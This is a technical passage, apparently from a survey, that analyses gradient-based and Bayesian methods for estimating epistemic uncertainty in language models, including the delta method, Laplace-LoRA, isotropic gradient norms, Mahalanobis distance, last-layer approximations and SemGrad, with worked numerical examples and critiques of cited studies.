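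Statisticians call this the delta method. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) describes its two components as parameter sensitivity (g) and parameter uncertainty (Σ). Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, trace the method back to 1765. They show that, under strong conditions, its error shrinks faster than the variance as training data accumulate. With four times the data, the variance falls to a quarter and the error to about an eighth.

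### Estimating the covariance

The Laplace approximation obtains Σ from the curvature of the training loss, so parameters that the data determine well get small variances. Treating the logarithm of the posterior as quadratic around θ* makes the posterior a bell curve with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.

F is the Fisher information, a measure of curvature computed from the gradients of the training examples. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the precision (inverse variance) of a prior that is the same for every parameter.

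A small classifier with two weights, which chooses between answers A and B, shows what Σ contributes. Its training data contain 1,000 examples with input (1, 0) and 10 with input (0, 1), and in each group half the correct answers are A. The trained classifier gives A a probability of 0.5 for both inputs. Each example adds 0.25 to the curvature for its weight, so with λ = 1 the weights have variances of 1/251 and 1/3.5. The squared length of g is 0.0625 for both inputs, but entirely because of Σ, the variance of the prediction is about 72 times as large for the rare input (0.018) as for the common one (0.00025).

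For a language model with 7 billion parameters, Σ would have 49 billion billion entries. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, therefore apply the Laplace approximation only to the weights of a LoRA adapter, which they call Laplace-LoRA. Their adapters for Llama2-7B have roughly 6 million weights, so Σ would still have about 36 trillion entries. To reduce this number, they treat each layer separately and approximate its part of F by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two smaller ones. One describes the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter matrix of 8 × 4,096 weights, the smaller matrices are 8 × 8 and 4,096 × 4,096. The second is as big as the pretrained weight matrix that LoRA avoids training, so Yang and colleagues compress it too.

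For each question, Laplace-LoRA linearises the logits, which are the scores the model gives the possible answers before the softmax. The covariance of the logits is then JΣJᵀ, where J contains their gradients. The user draws random logits from a Gaussian with this covariance, converts each draw to probabilities and averages the results. Yang and colleagues report considerably better calibration on six sets of common-sense questions. They can also choose λ from the fine-tuning data, without a separate validation set.

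Laplace-LoRA's posterior contains no uncertainty about the pretrained weights, a limitation it shares with the other adapter methods. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the method for the memory its Kronecker factors need and for requiring backpropagation for every new question. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes the same kind of curvature for a fixed model without an adapter.

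There are other ways to estimate a covariance from curvature, and the choice may matter little. According to *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap* (2021), three standard estimates of Σ gave almost perfectly correlated uncertainties in two deep networks. But all three require training data, which the developers of language models rarely release.

### Assuming isotropic covariance

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid estimating Σ by assuming that it is isotropic, meaning that every parameter has the same variance σ² and varies independently of the others. Then Σ = σ²I and

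gᵀΣg = σ²‖g‖².

The squared gradient norm ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g. The factor σ² is unknown, but it is the same for every question put to one model, so it does not affect how the questions rank. Grünefeld and colleagues set it to 1.

In the small classifier, this assumption discards the information about how much data the model has seen, so the common and the rare input get the same score. The score can then reflect missing knowledge only if that lack of knowledge also changes the gradient.

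Logistic regression shows how strongly the gradient depends on confidence. With input x and weights w, the probability of an answer is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x)). Its gradient with respect to w is p(1 − p)x, so

‖g‖² = p²(1 − p)²‖x‖².

If x is (1, 2), then ‖x‖² is 5. The score is 0.3125 when p is 0.5, about 0.011 when p is 0.95, and 0.000005 when p is 0.999. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a false answer with a probability of 0.95 gets about 1/28 of the score at p = 0.5. The score also falls when p is close to zero, so a rarely sampled answer can score as low as a confident one.

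A low score is correct if all plausible parameter settings give the same false answer high probability, since Bayesian epistemic uncertainty is then low. But the straight-line approximation can also miss disagreement between settings. Suppose w · x is 2.94 in the trained model, which gives p = 0.95, and that the plausible values lie 3 above and 3 below it with equal probability. The answer's probability is then either 0.997 or 0.486, with a variance of 0.065. The delta method gives 0.0475² × 9, or 0.020, even with the exact variance of w · x. Laplace-LoRA avoids this error because it linearises the scores before the softmax. In this example, the gradient of w · x is x, whose squared length is 5 at every level of confidence.

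Grünefeld and colleagues also compute an aleatoric estimate, p(1 − p), from the trained model's prediction. They derive it by assuming that this prediction equals the posterior average. Under that assumption, however, p(1 − p) is the total variance, as the law of total variance shows. The straight-line approximation gives the same result, because the expected Bernoulli variance works out as

E[p_θ(1 − p_θ)] = p(1 − p) − gᵀΣg.

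The derivation by Grünefeld and colleagues drops the last term, which is the epistemic part. The two models that assign an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an aleatoric variance of 0.09, but a single model that reproduces their average of 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.25. The error is small when epistemic uncertainty is small, but their "aleatoric" score is better understood as an estimate of total uncertainty.

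### From one token to a whole answer

Because the probability of a complete answer shrinks with its length, Grünefeld and colleagues use the mean token probability instead. Its gradient ḡ is the mean of the individual tokens' gradients g₁, …, g_T, and one backward pass is enough to compute it. Its squared norm is

‖ḡ‖² = (1/T²) × (the sum of every ‖g_t‖² + the sum of every g_t · g_s with t ≠ s).

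The cross-terms g_t · g_s are positive when the same parameter change would raise the probabilities of both tokens, and negative when it would raise one and lower the other. For two tokens whose gradients both have length 1, the score is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. Grünefeld and colleagues regard the cross-terms as an advantage over averaging separate token scores because the cross-terms reflect uncertainty about the whole sequence.

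Opposite gradients leave the mean probability unchanged, but the answer may still be uncertain. One plausible parameter setting could favour the first token and another the second.

A more practical problem is that the score depends on the answer's length. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened and writes a ten-token sentence in which only the token for the year has a sizeable gradient. The sentence's score is 1/100 of what it would have been if the model had replied with the year alone, although the model's knowledge is the same. Comparisons between questions are safest when the answers have similar length and form.

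### The case for isotropy

Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that isotropy is a strong assumption, but one of their arguments for it is that the available alternative is worse. Without the original training data, a user would have to estimate Σ from substitute text. The parameters that matter for this text would appear well determined, and the others would appear uncertain, whatever the original data contained. The identity matrix is also wrong, but its errors do not favour any subject, and they write that ignorance "may be preferable to bias".

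They tested this on three artificial problems in which a small network classifies points in a plane, estimating Σ from only the upper or only the lower half of the training data. Each estimate lowered the uncertainty in the half it came from. When the classes formed concentric rings, the ratio of average uncertainty in the upper half to that in the lower half was 0.05 with the upper-half estimate and 19.10 with the lower-half estimate, compared with 1.06 for the identity. The advantage was less clear on the XOR problem, where opposite quadrants belong to the same class. There the identity gave a ratio of 1.45 and one of the estimates gave 0.62, which is proportionally only slightly further from 1.

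Grünefeld and colleagues ran a test with real text from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise which group a post came from. They then estimated the covariance of its final layer from posts on a single broad subject and compared the resulting uncertainties with those from a sample pooled across all subjects.

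| Covariance | Spearman correlation with the pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Representative sample of all four subjects | 0.984 |
| Identity | 0.979 |
| Science only | 0.962 |
| Recreation only | 0.946 |
| Computers only | 0.928 |
| Politics and religion only | 0.920 |

Each estimate based on a single subject gave that subject too little uncertainty relative to the others. Adding subjects usually helped, but only 2 of the 10 combinations of two or three subjects gave more even results across subjects than the identity.

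The experiment shows that substitute data can bias the estimate, but its design also favours the identity. The final layer has 15,380 parameters, but each covariance estimate used 200 posts, which can provide curvature in at most 200 directions. In all other directions, the estimate is just the prior, which is the identity because λ was set to 1. The pooled reference is also mostly prior, so a high correlation with the identity is unsurprising. Someone estimating Σ for a general language model would also probably choose varied text over posts about one subject, and the representative sample did slightly better than the identity.

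Their other main argument is that the curvature of large networks is typically large in a few directions and close to zero in nearly all the rest. Where F is close to zero, (F + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, which is isotropic. Grünefeld and colleagues cite studies of language models in which λ completely overwhelmed the curvature. But in those studies λ was a damping term added to keep the calculation stable, so its dominance shows how much damping the researchers used, not how tightly the training data constrain the parameters.

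Counting directions also doesn't account for where the gradients point. F is built from the gradients of training examples, so the gradient of a familiar question probably lies largely in the few directions where Σ is far from isotropic. Suppose the variance is 0.01 in the well-determined directions and 1 elsewhere, and two questions both have ‖g‖² = 1. If the well-determined directions account for 90% of the first gradient's squared length and 10% of the second's, the variances for the two questions are 0.109 and 0.901. Assuming isotropy would miss this difference, even if 99.9% of all directions had a variance of 1.

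Grünefeld and colleagues could reply that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to reduce the loss gradients of individual training examples, so the gradient of a familiar question may be small even without Σ. This is plausible for facts that the model has learned well. But the gradient may then be small mainly because the answer's probability is close to 1, which the user can already see from the output.

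They also cite the identity matrix's success in related tasks, such as finding the training examples that influenced a prediction or detecting inputs unlike the training data. This success supports it as a practical choice, though none of these tasks measures posterior variance.

### Comparison with sampled posteriors

For small networks, researchers can check the squared gradient norm against the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw a long sequence of parameter settings in which more plausible settings appear more often. The variance of an answer's probability across these settings is a direct estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues compared this variance with the squared gradient norm and the Laplace approximation.

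| Problem | Spearman correlation, squared gradient norm | Spearman correlation, Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three further problems with more than two classes, the squared gradient norm had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. These results are encouraging for a method that needs only one backward pass, but the correlations varied widely across classification problems, from 0.44 to 0.99.

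In classification, the Laplace approximation hardly improves on the identity, and Grünefeld and colleagues take this as a sign that curvature matters little. If so, the low correlations on XOR and rings must come mainly from something the two methods share, such as the straight-line approximation or the reliance on a single set of trained parameters. Both scores also contain the factor that shrinks with confidence, which alone could produce much of the agreement with MCMC. Grünefeld and colleagues compare p(1 − p) only with the aleatoric reference, so their results do not show how well this simpler quantity tracks epistemic uncertainty.

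Regression, where the network predicts a number, removes that factor because no softmax or logistic function compresses the output. Assuming isotropy then visibly worsens the estimate. The network fitted to the curve had 97 parameters, and its loss curvature was about 15,000 times greater in the most tightly determined direction than in the least. The identity matrix gave a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation. However, the Laplace approximation used the true training data, which users of language models normally lack.

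Grünefeld and colleagues then varied the size of the network on the rings problem. The correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell unevenly to 0.66 with 17,412, and recovered to 0.87 with about 1 million parameters. They attribute the recovery to networks having more parameters than training examples, which means the data leave most directions in parameter space undetermined.

MCMC becomes impractical for larger networks, so the paper uses mean-field variational inference as the reference for them, which fits a separate bell curve to each parameter. The Spearman correlation stayed at 0.96 or above up to 67 million parameters. This reference treats the parameters as independent, as isotropy does, so it can reveal errors from giving every parameter the same variance but not from ignoring how the parameters vary together. The Pearson correlation, which compares the values instead of their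 ranks, fell from 0.79 at 266,000 parameters to 0.70 at 67 million, which conflicts with the paper's description of the trend as monotonically improving.

Grünefeld and colleagues then test language models with between 1 billion and about 14 billion parameters, and nobody has compared the score with a sampled posterior at that size. The artificial problems also differ from language modelling in that their inputs are points in a plane and they have only a few possible answers.

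### The expected gradient norm

An earlier result by Wang and Ji links gradients to epistemic uncertainty without the delta method. They examine how far a classifier's prediction moves, measured by KL divergence, when small random changes Δ are made to its parameters. For small changes, they show, the average divergence is at most

E[‖∇ ln p(y)‖] × E[‖Δ‖].

The first factor, the expected gradient norm, is the average length of the gradient of ln p(y) over the possible answers y, weighted by their probabilities. In the logistic example it equals 2p(1 − p)‖x‖, which is 1.12 when p is 0.5 and 0.21 when p is 0.95. It also falls as confidence rises, but by a factor of 5 instead of 28.

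The bound is valid but loose. If p is 0.5 and the parameters move along x far enough to change w · x by 0.01, the divergence is 0.0000125 nats and the bound is 0.005, which is 400 times as large. The ratio grows as the change shrinks, because halving the change halves the bound but divides the divergence by four. As with the distance between hidden states in Feature Gaps, an upper bound does not guarantee that questions rank in the right order.

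Wang and Ji also claim that, with unlimited training data, the gradient of the output is zero for familiar inputs. The small classifier is a counterexample. If half the correct answers for an input are A, p stays at 0.5 and the squared gradient norm stays at 0.0625, however much data is added. But epistemic uncertainty would vanish, because Σ shrinks as data accumulate. A gradient norm without Σ can therefore be high just because a question has several valid answers.

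In their experiments, Wang and Ji modified the expected gradient norm in several ways, including by giving more weight to later layers. In the delta method, this amounts to assuming that those layers are more uncertain, rather than assuming isotropy. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the weighting raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers from 0.81 to 0.87. The benefit was much smaller for ranking predictions by how likely they were to be correct. Averaged over four datasets, the full method scored 0.904 on a measure of this ranking, against 0.902 for output entropy, which requires no gradient.

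### Scale and cost

The unknown factor σ² does not affect the ranking of answers within a model, but it prevents comparisons between models. Suppose an answer from one model has a squared gradient norm of 0.3 and an answer from another has 0.1. If σ² is 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, the variances are 0.003 and 0.01, so the answer with the lower norm is more uncertain.

The scale also depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With a = b = 1 and an input of 1, the squared gradient norm of the output is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the squared norm is about 100. In a larger network, rescaling one part would change the score more for some questions than for others, so even the ranking partly depends on an arbitrary choice. Grünefeld and colleagues tried dividing the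 score by the squared length of the parameter vector, but this did not make it transfer between language models. Because the scale depends on the parameterization, the ratio of the score to p(1 − p) does not show what share of the uncertainty is epistemic.

The score's clearest advantage is speed. Grünefeld and colleagues timed it with four language models on an Nvidia H100 GPU, excluding the time to generate the original answer.

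| Method | Extra work per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | One backward pass | 0.06–0.15 |
| P(True) | Five sampled alternatives and one forward pass | 3.06–7.14 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 5.24–11.29 |

P(True) spends most of its time sampling the alternatives listed in its prompt. A version that shows the model only the proposed answer would need a single forward pass, so the comparison overstates the time self-evaluation requires. The gradient method also requires access to the weights and more memory than a forward pass, whereas the count-based version of semantic entropy needs only text.

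### Gradients along a reasoning trace

Each score takes little compute, so researchers can track it through a long output. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, applied the score to the intermediate text that models write before a final answer. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K math problems and ProntoQA logic puzzles.

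At every token, the study computed the squared gradient norm, p(1 − p) and the entropy of the next-token distribution, both for the token the model wrote next and for its final answer. It summarized each of the six resulting series by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. It then trained a logistic regression on these summaries from labelled traces to predict whether the final answer was correct.

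With all these features, the AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.727 and 0.807. The gradient features of the written tokens alone reached 0.549 to 0.778 and beat the entropy features for three of the five models. On ProntoQA, they did worse than the entropy features for all five models and were close to chance for four. Gradients evidently carry some information about errors in mathematical reasoning, but a classifier trained on correctness does not show that this information reflects epistemic uncertainty.

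In traces that led to a wrong answer, the gradient score for the written tokens tended to be higher than in correct traces, while the score for the final answer was lower. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues suggest that models take poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembles their training data. This explanation relies on the isotropy assumption, because the score contains no direct information about the training data. Answer length might also explain the pattern. For three of the models, the "final answer" was usually the whole last paragraph, and averaging gradients over more tokens tends to lower the score. If wrong answers came with longer last paragraphs, that alone would lower their scores.

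Single peaks are hard to interpret, as one problem shows. Qwen 3 had to calculate how much more likely one result of a die roll was than another, and it wrongly gave a ratio instead of a difference. When it settled on the ratio, its uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest relative peaks in both the correct and the incorrect trace came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, where the gradient probably reflected formatting more than reasoning.

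## When a gradient-based estimate can be computed from hidden states

Computing the squared gradient norm requires a backward pass because Grünefeld and colleagues treat every model parameter as uncertain. If only the output layer's parameters are treated as uncertain, the gradient can be computed from values the forward pass has already produced.

### The gradient of the output layer

The output layer multiplies the last hidden state h by a matrix W to obtain the logits, Wh. When logit k rises, the probability of token c changes at the rate p_c(δ_ck − p_k), where δ_ck is 1 if k = c and 0 otherwise. Logit k changes with the weight W_kj at the rate h_j. The product of these two rates is the gradient for that weight, and the sum of the squares over all weights is

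‖g‖² = p_c² · Σ_k (δ_ck − p_k)² · ‖h‖².

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model writes the first one, and ‖h‖² is 4. The sum over k is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, so the score is 0.49 × 0.14 × 4 = 0.2744. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is about 0.0023.

The formula also extends to the mean token probability of a whole answer. If a_t is the vector of the rates p_c(δ_ck − p_k) at position t, the score for T tokens is

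‖ḡ‖² = (1/T²) Σ_t Σ_s (a_t · a_s)(h_t · h_s).

Two tokens therefore reinforce each other only if both their rates and their hidden states are similar.

For a single token, the score is closely related to p(1 − p), which Grünefeld and colleagues use as their aleatoric estimate. The sum over k is about (1 − p_c)² when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, and 2(1 − p_c)² when one alternative has all of it. The score is therefore between one and two times [p_c(1 − p_c)]²‖h‖². Many current language models rescale the hidden state just before the output layer, which keeps its length roughly constant. If the length is exactly constant, the score and p(1 − p) can rank two tokens differently only when their values of p(1 − p) are within a factor of √2. The output layer's isotropic score therefore adds little information to the token probabilities.

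### A Laplace approximation for the output layer

Under isotropic covariance, the estimate depends on the hidden state only through its length. A last-layer Laplace approximation also uses the hidden state's direction, by comparing it with the hidden states of the training data.

The calculation is simplest for a linear layer that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each training example with hidden state h_i adds the outer product h_i h_iᵀ, a matrix of all products of two of its entries, to the curvature of the loss. If A is the sum of these matrices and λ is the precision of the prior, the weights have covariance (A + λI)⁻¹, and the variance of the prediction is

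hᵀ(A + λI)⁻¹h.

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on the last layer's input features, and as exact for Gaussian noise within a single batch of data.

With a softmax, an example's contribution to the curvature also depends on its output probabilities. The Kronecker approximation splits the curvature into one part that depends on the output layer's inputs and another that depends on the output probabilities. The output layer's inputs are the hidden states, so the input part is A, up to scale. The variance of the answer's probability is then roughly hᵀ(A + λI)⁻¹h times a factor that depends on the output probabilities. Users have to collect A once, after which scoring a new answer needs only a forward pass.

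Suppose hidden states have two entries, A is diag(100, 1) and λ is negligible. The reference data then have 100 times as much squared length in the first direction as in the second. A unit vector has a variance of 1/100 in the common direction and 1 in the rare direction. The mixed vector (0.8, 0.6) has a variance of 0.366. The Laplace variance therefore acts as a distance from familiar hidden states. In a direction absent from the reference data, it rises to 1/λ, a value set by the prior alone.

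Yang and colleagues define a version of Laplace-LoRA that treats only the adapter weights at the output layer as uncertain. In principle, this version can avoid the backward pass that the full method needs for every new question.

### Mahalanobis distance and other density scores

Density scores measure how unusual a hidden state is among a set of reference states. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the reference states' mean μ and covariance matrix S:

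D² = (h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ).

A given distance counts for more in a direction where the reference states vary little than in one where they vary a lot.

For a linear layer with an adjustable intercept and a negligible λ, the Laplace variance with n reference states is exactly (1 + D²)/n, where D is the Mahalanobis distance. The two scores therefore rank all hidden states in the same order. If D² stays at 9, the variance falls from 0.01 with 1,000 reference states to 0.001 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, so the Mahalanobis distance preserves its ranking across hidden states but not its amount.

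The output layers of many language models have no intercept, which weakens the correspondence between Laplace variance and Mahalanobis distance. Suppose hidden states are single numbers and the reference states are 9 and 11. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0 for a new state of 10 and 25 for a state of 5. Without an intercept, the Laplace variance is 100/202, or 0.50, for the state of 10 and 0.12 for the state of 5. The less familiar state has the lower variance because all lines through the origin give similar predictions for inputs near zero, even unfamiliar ones.

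An input's distance from the training data also differs from uncertainty about the answer's probability. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, even when the input is far from the training data. This is often true, but it can fail when the logit's standard deviation is large relative to its mean. If the logit has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, a logit one standard deviation below the mean still gives a probability of 0.993. If the standard deviation is 10, it gives 0.018, so plausible classifiers disagree strongly.

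Two variants adjust the reference. *Relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad collection of text, so it is high for answers that are unusual for the task but ordinary in general. Robust density estimation first reduces the number of dimensions and then estimates the covariance while limiting the influence of outliers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging the last layer's hidden states over the generated tokens before computing any of these distances.

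### Results on question answering

In this form, density scores are poor at detecting wrong answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks, including short questions based on Wikipedia, using three chat models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Mahalanobis distance and its relative variant each ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and robust density estimation did so in 7.

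Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers need not have unusual hidden states, since the same model produces both them and correct answers. The size of the reference set may also matter. They fitted the distances to 1,000 training examples per task, using one averaged hidden state per answer. The covariance of 1,000 vectors can describe variation in at most 999 directions, while these models' hidden states have at least 4,096 dimensions. The scores could therefore depend heavily on how the software treats the remaining directions.

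In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results with a method that computes a distance for each token and averages the distances, instead of averaging the hidden states first. Restricting the reference set to tokens from sufficiently good answers raised the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on a medical question set. Middle layers usually worked better than the last one. They also train a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances at all layers, with the answer's probability as an optional input.

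The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. SciQ contains science questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.687 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.669 | 0.171 | 0.466 | 0.220 |
| Regression on relative distances | 0.394 | 0.251 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| Regression on relative distances and probability | 0.702 | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 |

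On TriviaQA, the distances alone did far worse than the probability of the answer, and combining the two added only 0.015 to the PRR. On MMLU, the combination doubled the PRR. It increased generation time by less than 8%, compared with at least 315% for methods that sample several answers.

These gains do not show that distance measures epistemic uncertainty well, because the regression is trained on answer quality, like a correctness probe, and the reference set also depends on quality labels. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined score on other datasets, its PRR on TruthfulQA fell to 0.122, below the 0.277 scored by the answer's probability alone.

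### What the output layer leaves out

If an estimate treats only the output layer as uncertain, it takes the hidden state as known. Suppose some pretraining runs say a bridge opened in 1932 and others say 1933, because their earlier layers produce different hidden states for the question. In each run, the output layer was trained on many examples of both years and reliably maps the hidden state to the year it represents. The last-layer variance is therefore close to zero in every run, even though the runs disagree almost completely about the answer.

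At one token position, the gradient for any weight matrix is the outer product of the vector entering the layer and a vector describing how the answer's probability depends on the layer's output. The forward pass provides the first vector at every layer. The second has a simple formula at the output layer, but at earlier layers it depends on everything that comes after, so the backward pass has to compute it. The full isotropic score is the sum of the squared gradient norms of all layers, so the output layer's score is a lower bound on it. The two scores rank questions in the same order if the output layer's share of the full score is the same for every question, but this is not guaranteed.

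Gillis and Trappenberg criticise last-layer methods for ignoring epistemic uncertainty in the features. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, conclude instead that this uncertainty lies in how the network uses its features, not in the features themselves. They compared a linear approximation of the network in all its parameters with one in only the last layer's parameters. To sample from each posterior, they moved the parameters to random points around their trained values and then retrained the approximation on the data, which leaves the samples spread out where the data do not constrain them.

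One comparison used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each prediction's score measured how much its probability varied across the samples.

| Uncertain parameters | AUROC for wrong predictions | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

Wilson and colleagues found no statistical difference in AUROC, though a small difference could easily go undetected in five runs. The two approximations also performed similarly in regression and image classification. These results are good evidence that the one that takes less compute is adequate for such tasks, but they don't support the broader conclusion about features. Both approximations start from a single trained network, whereas deep ensembles, whose members learn different features, did best on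 the image tasks that included them. Classifying reviews also requires little factual recall, for which differences between pretraining runs would matter.

Their theory predicts that, in very wide, randomly initialised networks, the last layer is at a disadvantage only when training examples greatly outnumber the units in a layer. Language models meet this condition, since they train on trillions of tokens and have hidden states with thousands of entries. In small networks, the disadvantage disappeared after training, but nobody has established that it does in language models. Researchers also disagree about earlier evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues as showing that last-layer methods perform comparably to a full Bayesian network, whereas Gillis and Trappenberg cite it as showing that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit.

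Some models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the output logits. Changing an entry of this matrix affects the answer both directly and through the representation of the prompt, but the closed formula covers only the direct effect. The output layer's score can therefore be too high or too low. For example, if the direct gradient for a weight is 0.3 and the gradient through the prompt is −0.2, the total is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, but the formula gives 0.09.

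A more serious problem for Laplace and density scores is that they depend on the reference data. Changing A from diag(100, 1) to diag(1, 100) swaps the familiar and unfamiliar directions. In the newsgroup experiment by Grünefeld and colleagues, after the overall difference in scale was removed, the covariance estimated from computer posts gave 0.28 times as much uncertainty as the pooled estimate for those posts and 1.88 times as much for posts about politics and religion.

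For a language model, A would have to come from the pretraining text to reflect what the model could have learned. Vazhentsev and colleagues use answers to questions from the same dataset because pretraining data are usually unavailable. Their distance measures whether an answer resembles good answers to similar questions. A question about when an obscure bridge opened can look ordinary by this measure, even if the pretraining text didn't include the date.

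### Where the two kinds of estimate meet

Whether a Bayesian estimate needs a backward pass depends largely on which parameters the user treats as uncertain.

| Uncertain parameters | Assumed covariance | What scoring an answer requires | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Isotropic | Token probabilities and hidden states | No |
| Output layer | Estimated from reference hidden states | Token probabilities, hidden states and the stored matrix A | No |
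| All layers | Isotropic | The gradient for every layer | Yes |
| All layers | Estimated from curvature | The gradient for every layer and a covariance estimate | Yes |

The output layer's score is derived from a gradient but can be computed without one. Part of the squared gradient norm is a function of the token probabilities, so its correlation with a score based on those probabilities is weak evidence that both measure epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, a last-layer Laplace variance should agree with Mahalanobis distance if both use the same reference data, because their formulas contain nearly the same distance. The isotropic gradient norm uses no reference data, so it has no such built-in agreement.

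A comparison can include the output layer's score as a baseline. If the full gradient norm predicts a Bayesian reference no better than this baseline, the backward pass has added nothing useful. If the full norm predicts it better, the improvement must come from the earlier layers or, in models that also use the output matrix to embed the input, from that matrix's role in representing the prompt.

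## Gradients with respect to inputs and hidden states, and detectors trained on gradients

The squared gradient norm keeps the question fixed and measures how an answer's probability responds to changes in the parameters. A backward pass can also show how the probability responds to changes in the question or in a hidden state while the parameters stay fixed. Suppose random noise with variance τ² shifts every entry of a hidden state h independently. If p is the answer's probability, a straight-line approximation gives

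Var(ln p) ≈ τ²‖∇_h ln p‖²,

where ∇_h ln p contains the rate at which ln p changes with each entry of h. The formula resembles the delta method with isotropic covariance, but the variance comes from changes in how the model represents the question, not from differences among plausible parameter settings.

Sensitivity to an input or hidden state can be very different from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a classifier with a single input h gives answer A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(ah + b))). If a is 0 and b could plausibly be 3 or −3, the probability of A is either 0.95 or 0.05. The plausible models give very different predictions, yet changing h affects neither. If instead abundant data show that a is 4 and b is 0, there is no epistemic uncertainty, but the gradient of ln p at h = 0 is 2. Such sensitivity can be correct. For example, a model that classifies numbers by whether they exceed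 100 should change its answer abruptly near 100.

### SemGrad and HybridGrad

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty*, propose SemGrad because parameter gradients can be large when a question simply has several valid answers, as in the small classifier whose correct answers were evenly split. Even in a perfectly trained model, the gradients for the individual answers only have to average to zero, so the gradient for any one answer can still be large.

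SemGrad assumes that rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the distribution of good answers. If a model's answers change sharply after such a rewording, its answer distribution must differ from the true one near that question. Li and colleagues interpret this instability as related to epistemic uncertainty. SemGrad uses a gradient to estimate the effect of small changes in meaning instead of testing many paraphrases.

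This requires a hidden state that represents the question's meaning. Chat models often add formatting tokens after the user's text, so the last token may not be the best choice, and early layers mainly represent the words themselves. Li and colleagues therefore compute a semantic preservation score for each layer and each of the last ten input tokens. The score is high if paraphrases of a question produce similar hidden states and questions with different meanings produce dissimilar ones. For a given model, the best token position was the same across datasets.

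The uncertainty score is the length of the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the chosen hidden state, ‖∇_h ln p‖. Because some words in an answer are redundant, Li and colleagues re-weight the output probabilities before taking the gradient.

HybridGrad combines this score with parameter gradients, which its developers consider still competitive when a question has a single correct answer. Hidden-state and parameter gradients are closely related. Suppose h feeds into a single layer that computes v = Wh, and let a be the gradient of ln p with respect to v. The gradient for W is the outer product ahᵀ, and the gradient for h is Wᵀa. One backward pass computes both, and both are zero if a is zero.

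Li and colleagues claim that SemGrad and HybridGrad outperform state-of-the-art methods, particularly on questions with several valid answers. They also report that SemGrad performs better with hidden states that preserve meaning more faithfully, which is some evidence that it responds to changes in meaning and not just to noise.

The claim that SemGrad remains valid however high the aleatoric uncertainty is too strong. Suppose a model has to name a French city, and a small change in the hidden state h shifts it from an even split between Lyon and Lille to 60/40. The gradient is not zero, although both answers are still valid. A low score also doesn't establish that the model knows the answer. If a model spreads its probability over the same forty possible birth years however the question is worded, the gradient is close to zero. The same is true if the model always repeats the same misconception,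 or if several pretraining runs each produce a model that is certain of a different opening year for a bridge. SemGrad therefore measures consistency across wordings, which a lack of knowledge may or may not reduce.

### Adding noise to the input embeddings

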